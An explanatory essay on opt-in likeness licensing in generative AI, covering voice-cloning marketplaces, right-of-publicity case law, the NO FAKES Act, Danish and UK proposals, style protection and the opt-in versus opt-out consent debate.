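# Opt-in likeness licensing as a model for consent in generative AI

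## What opt-in likeness licensing is

Under opt-in likeness licensing, a generative AI system must refuse to imitate a particular person's face, voice, persona or artistic style unless that person has agreed, usually for pay. Several companies already run services that work this way, mostly for voices. A narrator or singer supplies recordings, the company builds an imitation of the voice, customers pay to use it, and the narrator or singer gets a share.

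A person's likeness is the set of features by which others recognise them, mainly their face, body and voice. A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated imitation of a particular person's face or voice. The definition in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) covers both authorised and unauthorised replicas, so a replica does not necessarily wrong anyone. The musician Randy Travis, who has had limited speech since a stroke, used one to release his first new song in over a decade.

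Persona and style are looser categories. A persona is a recognisable public character, including manner of speaking, phrases and attitudes. A writer can imitate a comedian's persona on paper without using their voice or picture. Style means the recurring traits that mark works as one artist's, apart from the content of any single work. An artist may need years to develop a style, yet Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) write in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that style "remains difficult to define and quantify". In the United States, the right of publicity gives people some control over commercial use of their identity, while copyright generally leaves style free for others to imitate.

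An opt-in rule forbids use until the person agrees, while an opt-out rule allows it until the person objects. AI developers have mostly worked on an opt-out basis. A website owner who objects can post a robots.txt file, a convention from 1994 that tells automated crawlers which pages to avoid. Hutiri and colleagues explain that this protects creators poorly because copies of a work sit on sites the creator does not control, new AI systems keep appearing, some crawlers ignore the file, and an objection made after training comes too late.

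The registry behind the Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* campaign lets anyone mark a use as allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited, at no charge. A service could consult the registry under an opt-in or an opt-out rule. The scheme is opt-in only if the service also refuses to use the likeness of anyone who isn't listed.

### How a model comes to imitate someone

A generative model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often billions of them. Developers start with random weights, so the model produces nonsense. They then run many examples through it, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. A text model predicts the next token, which may be a word or part of one. Many image models train on pictures to which developers have added random speckle. The model learns to predict the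 speckle, using a caption as a guide, so that it can remove it.

Training a generative model takes many examples. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training* quotes industry figures of two billion captioned images, after filtering, for the image model Stable Diffusion and at least a million songs for a music model good enough to sell.

A model trained at that scale can often imitate famous people already, because their names and pictures recur throughout the training data. It needs additional training to imitate a lesser-known illustrator. One way is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds one style, face or voice to an existing model. The adapter might be trained on twenty of the illustrator's drawings, while the original model's weights stay unchanged. The model draws in the illustrator's style only when the adapter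 is loaded. Fine-tuning achieves a similar result by further training the model itself. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model a single subject, such as someone's pet, and then placing it in new scenes.

Cloning a voice takes very little audio. ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, fine-tunes a dedicated model for its professional clone. This works best with 30 minutes to three hours of recordings, according to ElevenLabs' *Instant vs professional voice cloning*. Its instant clone needs about a minute. It involves no new training, according to ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*; the model makes "an educated guess" from what it learned earlier. Both clones hold patterns of timbre, rhythm and accent, which ElevenLabs distinguishes from a recording of the voice. Anyone who has given a radio interview has therefore published enough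 audio for an instant clone. ElevenLabs requires explicit consent and a voice check before making one, and that check, rather than any technical difficulty, protects the person interviewed.

A prompt is the user's request, usually typed and sometimes accompanied by a picture or a recording. The model converts it into numbers and builds the output step by step. A text model picks a probable next word, adds it to the text and picks again. A diffusion image model starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a picture that fits the request emerges. Hutiri and colleagues give the example "Turn this image into a Ghibli anime style", a kind of request that went viral in early 2025. The user supplies a photograph and names Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Because the prompt names the studio, a service can check for permission before it generates anything.

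### Training use and output use

Training use, the copying of works to build a model, is one of two different acts that can provoke a complaint about consent. Books3, for example, is a collection of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Its texts went into the Pile, a larger dataset that developers have used to train several language models, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Writers whose books were copied have a grievance even if no model ever produces a sentence that resembles theirs.

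Output use is the generation of something that imitates a person or their work. The song "Heart on My Sleeve" was released in April 2023 with AI replicas of the voices of the musicians Drake and The Weeknd, neither of whom knew of it beforehand. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the song got about 600,000 plays on Spotify and more than 15 million views on social media. Drake's objection would apply even if the song's maker had paid for every recording used to create the replica.

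Permission for training does not carry over to output, or the reverse. Venable's *From Litigation to Deals* (2026), a law firm's briefing for the music business, separates training permissions from output permissions and adds a third set for prompting, which covers whether a user may ask for a living artist or a sound-alike. Hutiri and colleagues think creators have most to gain from control when output is generated. Creators who agree to training do so once and get no direct say over what the model later produces. A developer can also train the next model on the first one's output, and then no longer needs the original work.

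Opt-in likeness licensing mainly governs how a person's likeness is used in generated output. It also involves some training, since the platform has to build a clone or an adapter from the person's own recordings, but it doesn't govern how the underlying large model was trained. A company can have a signed contract for every voice in its catalogue and still generate those voices with a model trained on recordings whose speakers were never asked for consent.

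### The parties, and one request from contract to payment

Opt-in likeness licensing involves a person who agrees to be replicated, a platform that builds the replica, sells access to it and handles the money, and a user who writes the prompts and publishes the results. It also affects people who agreed to nothing but who resemble or compete with someone who did. An actor who happens to sound like a licensed voice may hear what seems to be their own voice in an advertisement. A narrator who declined may lose bookings to the replica of one who accepted. Film projects have already used digital extras in place of background actors, and the U.S. Copyright Office also points to voice actors who lost work to replicas.

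An audiobook narrator, for example, can offer a voice in the Voice Library, a catalogue run by ElevenLabs, by following the steps in the company's *Payouts*. The narrator first uploads around two hours of clean recordings, then reads a short text aloud within a time limit, which makes it harder to pass off someone else's recordings as one's own. Training the voice model typically takes a few hours. Staff then briefly review the voice before it appears in the catalogue.

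Under ElevenLabs' contract, the *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), a narrator may offer only their own, unaltered voice and may not live in Illinois. (The contract gives no reason, but Illinois has an unusually strict law on biometric data.) The narrator also picks a notice period, from immediate removal to two years. If the narrator withdraws the voice, customers who have already added it can keep using it until the period ends. A longer period may bring a higher rate, and the narrator can lengthen the period later but not shorten it.

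A paying subscriber adds the narrator's voice, types in a chapter and asks for audio. If the narrator has switched on moderation, software first checks the text against a list of prohibited categories, though ElevenLabs does not guarantee that it will catch everything. The model then reads the chapter in the narrator's voice. ElevenLabs calculates the narrator's reward from the number of characters, the subscriber's price plan and the narrator's notice period. The narrator would earn nothing if the subscriber were on a free plan. ElevenLabs pays the narrator every six to eight days once the balance passes a threshold, which is $10 in most countries.

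Nobody asked the narrator about the chapter, because consent in this scheme is a standing permission, with a few settings, that covers texts the narrator will never see. If the narrator withdraws consent, customers can't make new audio after the notice period ends, but they can keep using what they made before then.

The narrator also cannot know in advance how much a request will pay. ElevenLabs offers estimates without a guarantee, and caps the rate for automated telephone-style agents at one cent per minute of conversation. At that rate, a voice needs at least 1,000 minutes of conversation to reach the $10 threshold. *Kits Creator Voice Library Payment Documentation*, which covers Kits AI's catalogue of singing voices, lists a flat 20 cents for each minute of audio a user downloads, so a singer reaches $10 after 50 minutes. The products differ too much to say which company is more generous,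 but a singer can at least work out the Kits AI figure before signing.

### Where the idea came from

Musicians were the first to try opt-in likeness licensing. In July 2021 the Berlin-based composer Holly Herndon released Holly+, a free website that turned any uploaded audio into a version sung in her voice. In *Holly Herndon on the power of machine learning* (Darville, 2021), she said that chasing imitators with takedown notices would be very hard for anyone without "a team of lawyers", and that letting people play seemed more interesting. But official approval of a work would come from a DAO, an organisation whose members vote on a blockchain. Under the plan described in The Quietus' *Holly Herndon Launches AI Twin, Holly+*, half the profit from an approved work would go to its maker, 40 percent to the DAO's members and 10 percent to Herndon.

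Even this generous scheme was unclear about whether strangers could sell their work. In the interview Herndon said that people owned whatever they made with the tool and could publish it freely, but Vice's *Holly Herndon deepfaked herself into a digital twin* described a licence that barred commercial use without permission. Herndon also said that the openness depended on the technology's limits. Nobody would mistake the scratchy 2021 voice for her real one, but she said a closer likeness would raise "a whole new set of questions". The singer Grimes took up the idea in 2023 with a voice model that other people could use in their songs.

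Digital replicas were among the main issues when SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, went on strike in 2023. By then, film companies were already scanning the bodies of extras. The union won contract terms on consent and pay. The U.S. Copyright Office also mentions deepfake videos, intended to sway a union vote, in which a union leader appeared to urge members to reject a contract that the leader had negotiated.

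Consumer services followed in 2025. OpenAI's video app Sora let people record their own face and voice and choose who could use them. Holguin (2025) reported in *ElevenLabs launches a new "Iconic Marketplace" for licensing AI generated celebrity voices* that ElevenLabs opened a marketplace for celebrity voices in November with the public support of the actor Michael Caine. The company also worked with the agency CMG Worldwide to bring in the estates of dead performers, whose heirs would have to consent. Herndon had written the rules for her own voice, but on these services the company drafts the terms and performers choose among the settings it offers.

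### What a workable norm would have to achieve

For opt-in licensing to work as a general norm for AI, the consent has to be real. People need to understand which uses they are permitting, be able to refuse without losing their livelihood, and have some way to withdraw later.

Refusal has to be reliable for everyone else, including people who are not famous, have never heard of the service and have not put their name on any list. This group also includes the many artists who, as Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge, oppose AI in creative work no matter how precisely they could set the conditions.

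The terms also have to be good enough that many people sign up. Otherwise, users who want a particular voice will get it from tools that don't require consent, and the performers who did sign up will compete with free copies. Meeting one of these requirements does little to meet the others. For example, a service could refuse every request that names a real person and still have nothing to license, and a narrator's excellent contract doesn't help a colleague with a similar voice.

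## What a person can refuse: face, voice, persona and style

A licence is worth little if a customer can lawfully use the same thing without one. In most places the law gives people a fair amount of control over their face, less over their voice, very little over their persona and almost none over their style. That order roughly follows how easily strangers can agree on whose face, voice, persona or style it is.

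### Face

Friends, strangers and software usually agree on whose face a clear photograph shows. A person's claim to control their face doesn't depend on talent or fame. People have to show their faces in daily life, and others judge them by what they appear to have done, so someone can lose a job over a fake picture even if nobody makes money from it. Famous people have an additional claim because advertisers will pay to use their faces.

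American law protected private people first. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on about 25,000 posters without asking her. After a public outcry, the next year the state legislature banned the use of a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The statute is still in force and now covers voices too.

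The commercial version came in 1953, when two chewing gum companies fought in court over photographs of baseball players. A federal appeals court held that a player could sell exclusive rights to his picture, and called this the right of publicity. From then on, people could license their likeness as well as keep it private. Most states now recognise the right in some form, but no federal law does. It mainly covers commercial uses such as advertisements and merchandise, and largely exempts news reports, biographies and novels.

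A person's claim over their likeness can extend to look-alikes. In 1984 a New York court barred a Christian Dior advertisement featuring Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who closely resembled Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. Reynolds had agreed to the use of her own face, but Dior had used her to make readers think of Onassis. An image model can now generate a face that belongs to nobody but that most viewers would take for a certain actor. By the court's reasoning, the actor could object to an advertisement that used the face to evoke them. An unknown person who happened to look like the generated face would have a much weaker case, since nobody had set out to evoke them.

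### Voice and *Midler v. Ford*

A voice is harder to link to one person than a face. Listeners recognise a relative within a word or two, but many people sound alike, especially narrators trained in the same warm, neutral delivery. Copyright gives speakers little protection, because it covers a recording and not the voice on it. US copyright law expressly lets people make a new recording that imitates an old one, as long as they have the rights to the song, and an AI replica also produces a new recording.

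In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted the singer Bette Midler to perform "Do You Want to Dance", which she had recorded in the 1970s, in a television commercial for Ford. Her manager refused. The agency already had permission to use the song, so it hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backing singers for years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. People who heard the commercial told Midler they thought it was her.

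Midler lost at first, but a federal appeals court revived the case in 1988. The judges reasoned that California's statute on likeness didn't apply because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's, not Midler's. But they held that a seller who deliberately imitates a singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product has taken something that belongs to the singer. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000. The singer Tom Waits won more than $2 million on the same principle in 1992, over a sound-alike in an advertisement for corn chips.

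*Midler* is the closest thing American law has to a precedent for opt-in voice licensing, because it held that a company could not get around a singer's refusal by hiring an imitator. But each of its conditions leaves a gap. The voice must be widely known, and most narrators' voices are distinctive to their colleagues but unknown to the public. The imitation must be used to sell a product, and a song in a replica of a singer's voice may be the product itself rather than an advertisement for one. The claimant must also prove that the imitation was deliberate.

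That last condition would have mattered in the dispute between the actor Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* recounts that Johansson turned down OpenAI's request to use her voice for an AI assistant, and that the company then released a voice called Sky that sounded a lot like hers. The sequence is almost the same as in Midler's case, but OpenAI maintained that it had hired a different actress who spoke in her natural voice. It withdrew Sky after hearing from Johansson's lawyers, so no court had to decide whether the resemblance was intended. The radio host David Greene has since raised a similar question in a lawsuit against Google over the voice of an AI podcast tool.

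New York's old statute may suit less famous people better, because it applies whether or not the public knows them. In July 2025 a federal judge in Manhattan allowed two working voice actors to rely on it against Lovo, a company they accused of selling AI clones of their voices.

### State laws on digital replicas

In 2024 Tennessee, home to much of the country music business, rewrote its likeness law as the Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act. The act protects a voice that listeners can readily identify, whether real or simulated. With that wording, California's statute would have covered the imitation of Midler's voice, and she wouldn't have needed the court to find another basis for her claim. The Tennessee law also makes people liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. Record companies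 can enforce it on behalf of their contracted artists.

California passed two laws in the same year. One restricts contract terms that allow a replica to replace a performer's own work. The other requires the heirs' consent to use a replica of a dead performer's voice or likeness in a film, programme or recording for up to 70 years after death, with damages of at least $10,000. The main statute for living Californians still deals mainly with advertising and merchandise, so on paper a dead singer's heirs have a clearer claim against an AI-generated song than a living singer, who has to rely on court-made law such as *Midler*. A 2025 amendment made it easier to get a quick court order against an unauthorised use.

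Since 2021, New York has protected performers against some digital replicas for 40 years after their death. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed one measure that tightened the requirement for heirs' consent and another that requires advertisers to disclose computer-generated performers.

People in every state can hear a fake recording of a singer once it is online, and it's often unclear which state's law applies. A service that wants to refuse unlicensed voices also has no single rule to follow. These problems are the main argument for a federal law.

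### The NO FAKES Act

The leading federal proposal is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act. Senators have introduced versions of it since 2024. The current version dates from May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended text by voice vote on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

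The US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as reported by committee, would give every individual a property right to authorise digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The definition covers new, computer-generated, highly realistic representations that people can readily identify as a particular individual. It includes real performances altered enough to change their fundamental character. People would not have to be famous to sue. A winning plaintiff would recover legal fees and at least $5,000 per work from an individual, or $25,000 from most companies, which would make it more practical for a little-known narrator to go to court.

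The owner could license the right but not sell it outright while alive. A living adult would have to sign any licence personally, and most licences would be limited to ten years. After death the right would last ten years, and the heirs could renew it in five-year steps, up to 70 years after the death, by showing that they were still making authorised public use of the voice or likeness. The committee's amendment would make renewal much easier by requiring only that a recording or film in which the person is recognisable remain on sale. Streaming services keep old catalogues available more or less indefinitely, so the heirs of almost any recording artist could meet that test without doing anything new.

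The bill is narrower than the opt-in norm. It would make people liable for publishing or distributing an unauthorised replica, or for offering a product mainly designed, or marketed, to make unauthorised replicas of specific people. It wouldn't penalise someone merely for generating a replica, and it protects the makers of general-purpose tools from liability for what those tools can produce. It would probably cover an adapter trained to reproduce one actor's face, but it would not cover a large image model that can draw the same actor. An AI company could therefore comply with the law while fulfilling every request to imitate a living person, leaving its users liable for publishing the results.

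The committee also dealt with accidental resemblance. Someone who publishes a replica isn't liable if its resemblance to another person is purely coincidental and that other person either has no public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. Since lack of recognition is enough, a narrator who earns a living from a voice the public couldn't name would have no claim against a chance match. This seems hard on the narrator, but it's difficult to see an alternative. If every accidental match created liability, nobody could safely publish a synthetic voice, because somebody will sound like it.

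Labelling a fake "AI-generated" is not a defence. A seller who labels a fake song would be just as liable as one who doesn't, because the right concerns permission as well as deception.

The bill has stalled since June. On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its main sponsors, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if one senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, who had supported the bill in committee despite voicing reservations, objected, citing free speech (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). In late November Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, was still urging Congress to act (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026). Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

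Even if the bill passes, it won't create a single national rule. It would override state claims over replicas in expressive works such as songs and films, but it would keep state laws on replicas that were already in existence on 2 January 2025. California's two new laws took effect a day earlier, so they would survive, as would Tennessee's. New York's changes came in December 2025, after the cutoff, and might not survive.

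### Denmark and the United Kingdom

Denmark's government chose to put the protection in copyright law. Its draft bill of July 2025, with a planned start date of 31 March 2026, would let anyone object when others publish a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with an exemption for parody and satire unless the imitation amounted to seriously harmful misinformation. Performing artists would get separate protection against imitations of their performances. The placement is odd because copyright normally protects what people create, and people don't create their own faces, but it is practical because online platforms already have procedures for copyright complaints.

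The United Kingdom has no comparable right. Harbottle & Lewis' *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights*, a law firm's guide, describes "a patchwork of existing civil rights" that might apply to replicas. The most useful for celebrities is passing off, a claim against traders who mislead customers about who stands behind a product. The singer Rihanna won such a claim against the clothes shop Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt bearing a photograph of her, because buyers were likely to think she had approved the shirt. The judges added that English law contains no general right to control one's image. A seller who clearly labels a song as an unauthorised AI imitation misleads nobody, so may be safe from a passing-off claim, but the NO FAKES Act would make the same seller liable.

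Copyright doesn't fill the gap. Bosher's *Beyond Copyright*, written for the Musicians' Union, considers how a personality right might fill it. The government has been slow to take a position. In March 2026 it published a report on copyright and AI, and the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) noted that ministers planned to consult that summer on digital replicas and a possible personality right.

On 30 November 2026 performers were still asking for legislation. Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Olivia Colman were among 5,000 members of the performers' union Equity who signed an open letter to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. They asked for rights over personality, which the letter defined as "voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness", so that people could stop others from making malicious replicas of them. Their demand goes beyond the American bill because it covers making a replica as well as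 publishing it, and because it includes mannerisms, which belong more to persona than to likeness. But it is limited to malicious replicas, so it might not cover a flattering advertisement that used Colman's voice without paying her.

A bill from the Labour MP Chi Onwurah goes further. It would ban creating a "digital twin" of anyone without their explicit consent. *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* provisionally defines the term to include representations that simulate someone's knowledge, personality, values or preferences. This would cover deepfakes and also the profiles that advertisers build to predict what people will buy. Onwurah introduced the bill in September 2026 under a procedure that gives a backbencher ten minutes to make a case, and few bills introduced that way become law. It still shows how quickly a rule about faces can expand to cover every model of a person.

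### Persona: impressionists, parody and the dead

People can disagree about which traits make up a persona. *White v. Samsung*, the American case that went furthest in protecting one, concerned an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig, an evening gown and jewellery beside a game-show board. Vanna White, who turned the letters on *Wheel of Fortune*, sued. In 1992 the same appeals court that had ruled for Midler held that the robot wasn't a likeness of White but that Samsung might still have taken her identity. A jury awarded her $403,000.

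Judge Alex Kozinski objected that the decision gave celebrities a right over anything that reminds the public of them. Comedians and novelists remind the public of real people as part of their work, and impressionists do almost nothing else. When an impressionist says what a politician would never admit, the point depends on the resemblance. The impressionist also supplies the skill, and audiences know who is on stage. For these reasons, most people would think it absurd to require the politician's consent.

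The imitator's case is weaker when the imitation replaces the original. In 1981 a federal court in New Jersey considered a stage show in which a performer reproduced Elvis Presley's act, including his costumes. The judge thought Presley's estate would probably succeed on the right of publicity, because the show mostly copied Presley and added little comment, but let the performances continue in the meantime. Under this approach, what the audience comes for matters more than how close the imitation is. If the audience could have got the same thing from the person imitated, the imitator is competing with that person.

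An hour-long comedy special released online in January 2024 combined both problems. It presented new material in an AI imitation of the voice of George Carlin, the American comedian who died in 2008. Carlin's family sued, and the makers agreed to take it down. Before the agreement, a spokesperson for one of them had said that a human wrote the jokes. If so, the AI supplied only the voice, and the persona came from a writer. A law on digital replicas could remove the voice, but the writer would still be free to publish the same jokes as text or perform them on stage in Carlin's manner.

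The NO FAKES Act draws roughly the same line. Its definition covers only computer-generated, highly realistic replicas, which excludes human impressionists and cartoons. It also excludes a chatbot that writes in a comedian's phrases without using the comedian's voice. So a company could offer a text-only imitation of a living comedian without a licence under federal law, though using the comedian's name to sell the service might violate state law.

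Historical figures are harder, because the dead can't consent and their heirs may want to control how others remember them. The actress Olivia de Havilland was still alive, at 100, when she sued in California over her portrayal in the television drama *Feud*. An appeals court ruled against her in 2018 because requiring permission would have let the subjects of films approve their own portrayals. Viewers may mistake a realistic replica, unlike an actor in a wig, for a record of something that happened. In October 2025, OpenAI stopped its video app Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after users made disrespectful videos of him and his estate complained.

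The bill would allow replicas in documentaries and in historical or biographical works, even partly fictionalised ones, unless they gave a false impression that the person took part. King died in 1968, so his estate might hold the right until 2038 if it could show recent authorised use. Anyone could make a replica of Abraham Lincoln. A fixed term is crude, but it ensures that the heirs' veto eventually ends.

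### The free-speech objection

Cruz's objection on the Senate floor was about satire. Raw Story gave the examples of the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares on social media and the work of the satirical news site *The Onion*. Senators Mike Lee and Alex Padilla had also raised concerns in committee about speech, although Padilla thought the revised text was much improved.

The sponsors reply that the bill already excludes news, commentary, scholarship, satire and parody, unless the material is sexually explicit. Blackburn presented the bill as a tool against scams that would be illegal offline. Senator Chris Coons, its lead sponsor, pointed to years of hearings and called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

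This answers the worry about what a court would decide, but most disputes wouldn't reach one, because the bill works largely through takedown notices. Someone who believes a video contains an unauthorised replica of them notifies the platform, which must remove the video as soon as is feasible to be sure of avoiding liability. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, told Roll Call that this creates "a dangerous financial incentive for platforms to aggressively over-remove lawful content". TikTok and YouTube support the bill, even though they would have to run the takedown system.

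The details support NetChoice. The person complaining can sign electronically and needs to state a good-faith belief that the material is unauthorised and not exempt. The person who posted the video must reply with a physical signature witnessed by a notary, under penalty of perjury, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Even then, the platform may choose not to restore the video, and if it does, it must wait at least 14 days. Few amateur satirists will visit a notary to defend a joke about the week's news that will be out of date by the time it is restored.

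Posters and platforms also have some protection. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice, or doesn't consider in good faith whether an exemption applies, owes at least $25,000. Platforms face lower damages if they reasonably believe that a clip isn't a digital replica. But as worded, this doesn't seem to protect a platform that recognises the replica and reasonably believes it to be parody, which is the case that troubles the critics. Extending the provision to the exemptions, and letting posters sign electronically, would answer much of their objection without weakening anyone's claim against a fake advertisement.

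Courts have been sceptical of broad rules in this area. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. The man who sued the state had made a parody campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a public figure couldn't recover damages for distress caused by a magazine parody that nobody would take as fact. A consent rule for advertisements and songs can coexist with these decisions, but a rule that made satirists ask permission probably couldn't.

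### Style

Style has the weakest legal protection of the four, although it may be what an illustrator most wants to license. US copyright law protects particular works and excludes ideas, methods and systems. A painter can stop someone from copying a painting but not from painting other subjects with similar brushwork and colours. British and European copyright law makes a similar distinction.

In 1976 *The New Yorker* published a cover by Saul Steinberg that showed the world as a Manhattan resident might see it, with a few detailed city blocks in front and everything beyond the Hudson River squeezed into a strip. The poster for the 1984 film *Moscow on the Hudson* used the same idea, with Moscow on the horizon. A federal court ruled for Steinberg in 1987 because the poster's artist had also copied particular buildings and details from the cover. Steinberg did not own the idea or the sketchy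 style, so someone who had learned to draw like him and invented a new scene would not have infringed his copyright.

Judges don't always follow the rule that copyright doesn't protect style. Marvin Gaye's family won $5.3 million over the song "Blurred Lines", and when an appeals court upheld most of the verdict in 2018, a dissenting judge complained that the family had copyrighted a musical style. Afterwards, musicians worried about naming their influences in public.

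There are good reasons to leave style free. Artists learn by imitation, and what they later call their own style usually contains a lot of other people's. In 1869 Claude Monet and Pierre-Auguste Renoir painted the same riverside resort side by side, and a casual visitor could easily confuse the results. Even specialists can struggle to tell apart some Cubist paintings that Pablo Picasso and Georges Braque made around 1911. No sensible procedure could have assigned Impressionism or Cubism to one owner. In commercial art the owner would often be an employer, so a right in style might give Studio Ghibli's management a claim against a former Ghibli animator who opened a rival studio.

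Artists who want protection against AI don't generally dispute this history, but they argue that freedom to imitate did little harm when imitation was slow and few people could do it well. A student who copies an illustrator spends years at it, produces a limited number of pictures, and usually develops their own style. Someone using a model with an adapter can produce thousands of pictures in the illustrator's style in an afternoon and sell them to the illustrator's own clients.

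Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about a version of this argument in June 2025, in cases about copying books to train language models. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, compared the authors' complaint about competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the effort. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had offered little evidence that their sales had suffered. The U.S. Copyright Office agrees with Chhabria that flooding a market can count against a developer, even when no single output copies a work.

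That theory would give artists a claim against the copying of their work for training, but leave their style free to imitate. In its study of digital replicas, the Copyright Office considered protecting style directly and recommended against it for now. That seems correct for a general right in style, which would restrict human students as well as machines. A narrower rule could cover services that sell imitations of a named living artist. The customer's request would identify the artist, so nobody would have to define the style. Trademark law already gives artists some protection when a company uses their name in a way that suggests endorsement, but it may not cover a name that a customer types into a prompt and no buyer sees.

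For now, an illustrator who offers a style licence is selling permission to train on their original drawings, the use of their name and perhaps a promise of new work. A customer who wants only the style can use a service that doesn't check for permission. If the resulting picture doesn't copy a particular drawing, the illustrator will usually have no claim over it against the customer or the service.

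## What counts as consent

Most people whose faces, voices or drawings are online have never told an AI company whether it may use them. An opt-in rule treats their silence as refusal, while an opt-out rule treats it as permission. Few people ever respond, so the default determines the outcome for nearly everyone.

### The argument for asking first

The argument for opt-in assumes that a company needs someone's agreement before it imitates them or copies their work. Copyright already works this way. A publisher can't reprint a novel just because the novelist never objected. Hutiri and colleagues criticise opt-out for reversing this. The law on likeness supports the premise for faces and famous voices, but hardly at all for style.

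The argument also depends on the claim that silence isn't agreement. People may stay silent because they have never heard of the service, can't find the form or are busy with other things. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared organ donation across European countries. In Germany, where people had to sign up, about 12 percent were donors. In Austria, where everyone counted as a donor unless they objected, the figure was above 99 percent. Germans and Austrians are unlikely to differ that much in what they want, so most of the gap probably comes from people who kept the default.

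Opt-out might still be fair if objecting were easy, but nobody can object everywhere. An illustrator with drawings on 50 websites who wants to refuse 20 AI companies may have to object up to 1,000 times. Even if a site's robots.txt file disallows AI crawlers, a page redirect can erase that preference. Newer formats such as ai.txt let a site owner set separate preferences for training and output, but they only help if developers read them.

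The studies that Hutiri and colleagues review found that many bots rarely check even the old-format file, that bots comply less as the instructions become stricter, and that malicious bots pose as bots with more access. Other researchers found that CommonPool, a large dataset of captioned images, contains hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices. That number overstates how often developers ignored an opt-out, because a copyright notice doesn't mention AI. Hutiri and colleagues work for Sony, which owns large music and film catalogues and would gain from stricter rules. Still, the findings on crawlers are hard to dismiss, and an objection gives little protection if a company can ignore it without anyone noticing.

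The last premise is that developers can't easily undo training. A company that leaves out a willing artist can add the artist to its next model, but if it includes an unwilling one, the mistake may be permanent. This favours asking first, even if most artists would have said yes.

### The developers' case for opt-out

Developers dispute the first premise, at least for training, arguing that learning from published works is fair use and serves the public. If so, they don't need permission, and offering an opt-out is voluntary. Since 2019, European Union law has taken a middle position, letting companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining unless the owner has expressly reserved the right.

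Asking also costs money, and any one work is worth very little to a large model. If finding each owner and recording an answer cost ten cents per image, getting permission for the two billion images used to train Stable Diffusion would have cost $200 million, before any payment to the owners. Nick Clegg, who had recently left a senior job at Meta, said in May 2025 that if Britain alone required permission first, it would kill the country's AI industry overnight.

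Some copyright owners can't be found to give consent. Google scanned millions of library books, and in 2008 it reached a settlement with authors and publishers that would have let it sell out-of-print books unless their owners objected. Judge Denny Chin rejected the deal in 2011 and suggested that an opt-in version would answer many of the complaints. The parties never agreed on one, and readers never got the online library that the settlement promised. Some of the authors would surely have wanted the new readers it could have brought them.

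Opt-in would also shrink the pool of training data. Hutiri and colleagues accept that creators who block crawlers leave developers with less varied and lower-quality data. The loss might be worst for small languages, where a few publishers can hold much of the available text.

These are serious points about training, but they carry much less weight against opt-in for likeness. A company that sells voice imitations needs consent only from the people its customers ask for, not from everyone who has ever spoken online, and customers usually identify those people by typing a name or uploading a recording. If nobody can find a narrator, the customer can choose another voice. OpenAI's Sora let living people choose who could use their faces, but at first it let copyrighted characters appear unless their owners objected. Within days, the company promised those owners controls closer to opt-in. Lawmakers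 could require opt-in for replicas and still leave training to copyright law.

### Information and scope

Consent means little if people don't know what they are agreeing to. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, the voice actors suing Lovo, willingly made recordings for buyers on the freelance website Fiverr. According to their lawsuit, one buyer told Lehrman that the recordings were for academic research, and another told Sage that they were test scripts for radio advertisements. If that is true, neither actor agreed to have their voice cloned.

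An honest but vague description is a harder case. A company might truthfully tell a narrator that it wants recordings "to develop speech technology" without yet knowing whether it will build a navigation system or sell a replica. Because it couldn't explain the use more fully at the recording session, it would have to ask again once it had a particular one in mind. SAG-AFTRA won a rule of this kind in its 2023 film and television contract. According to its *FAQs on AI*, producers must give a "reasonably specific description" of each intended use, in a clause that stands out from the rest of the contract and that the performer signs or initials separately. Producers used to hide such permissions in their standard terms, according to the union's guidance.

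Scope is the range of uses a permission covers, and dubbing shows how hard it can be to set. An actor agrees to appear in a film in English, and the producer then uses a replica of the actor's voice to deliver the same lines in Spanish, perhaps with altered lip movements. The producer can fairly call this the same performance, since studios have long dubbed films. But the dub uses the actor's voice for words the actor never said and may be unable to check, and a clumsy translation will sound like the actor's own delivery.

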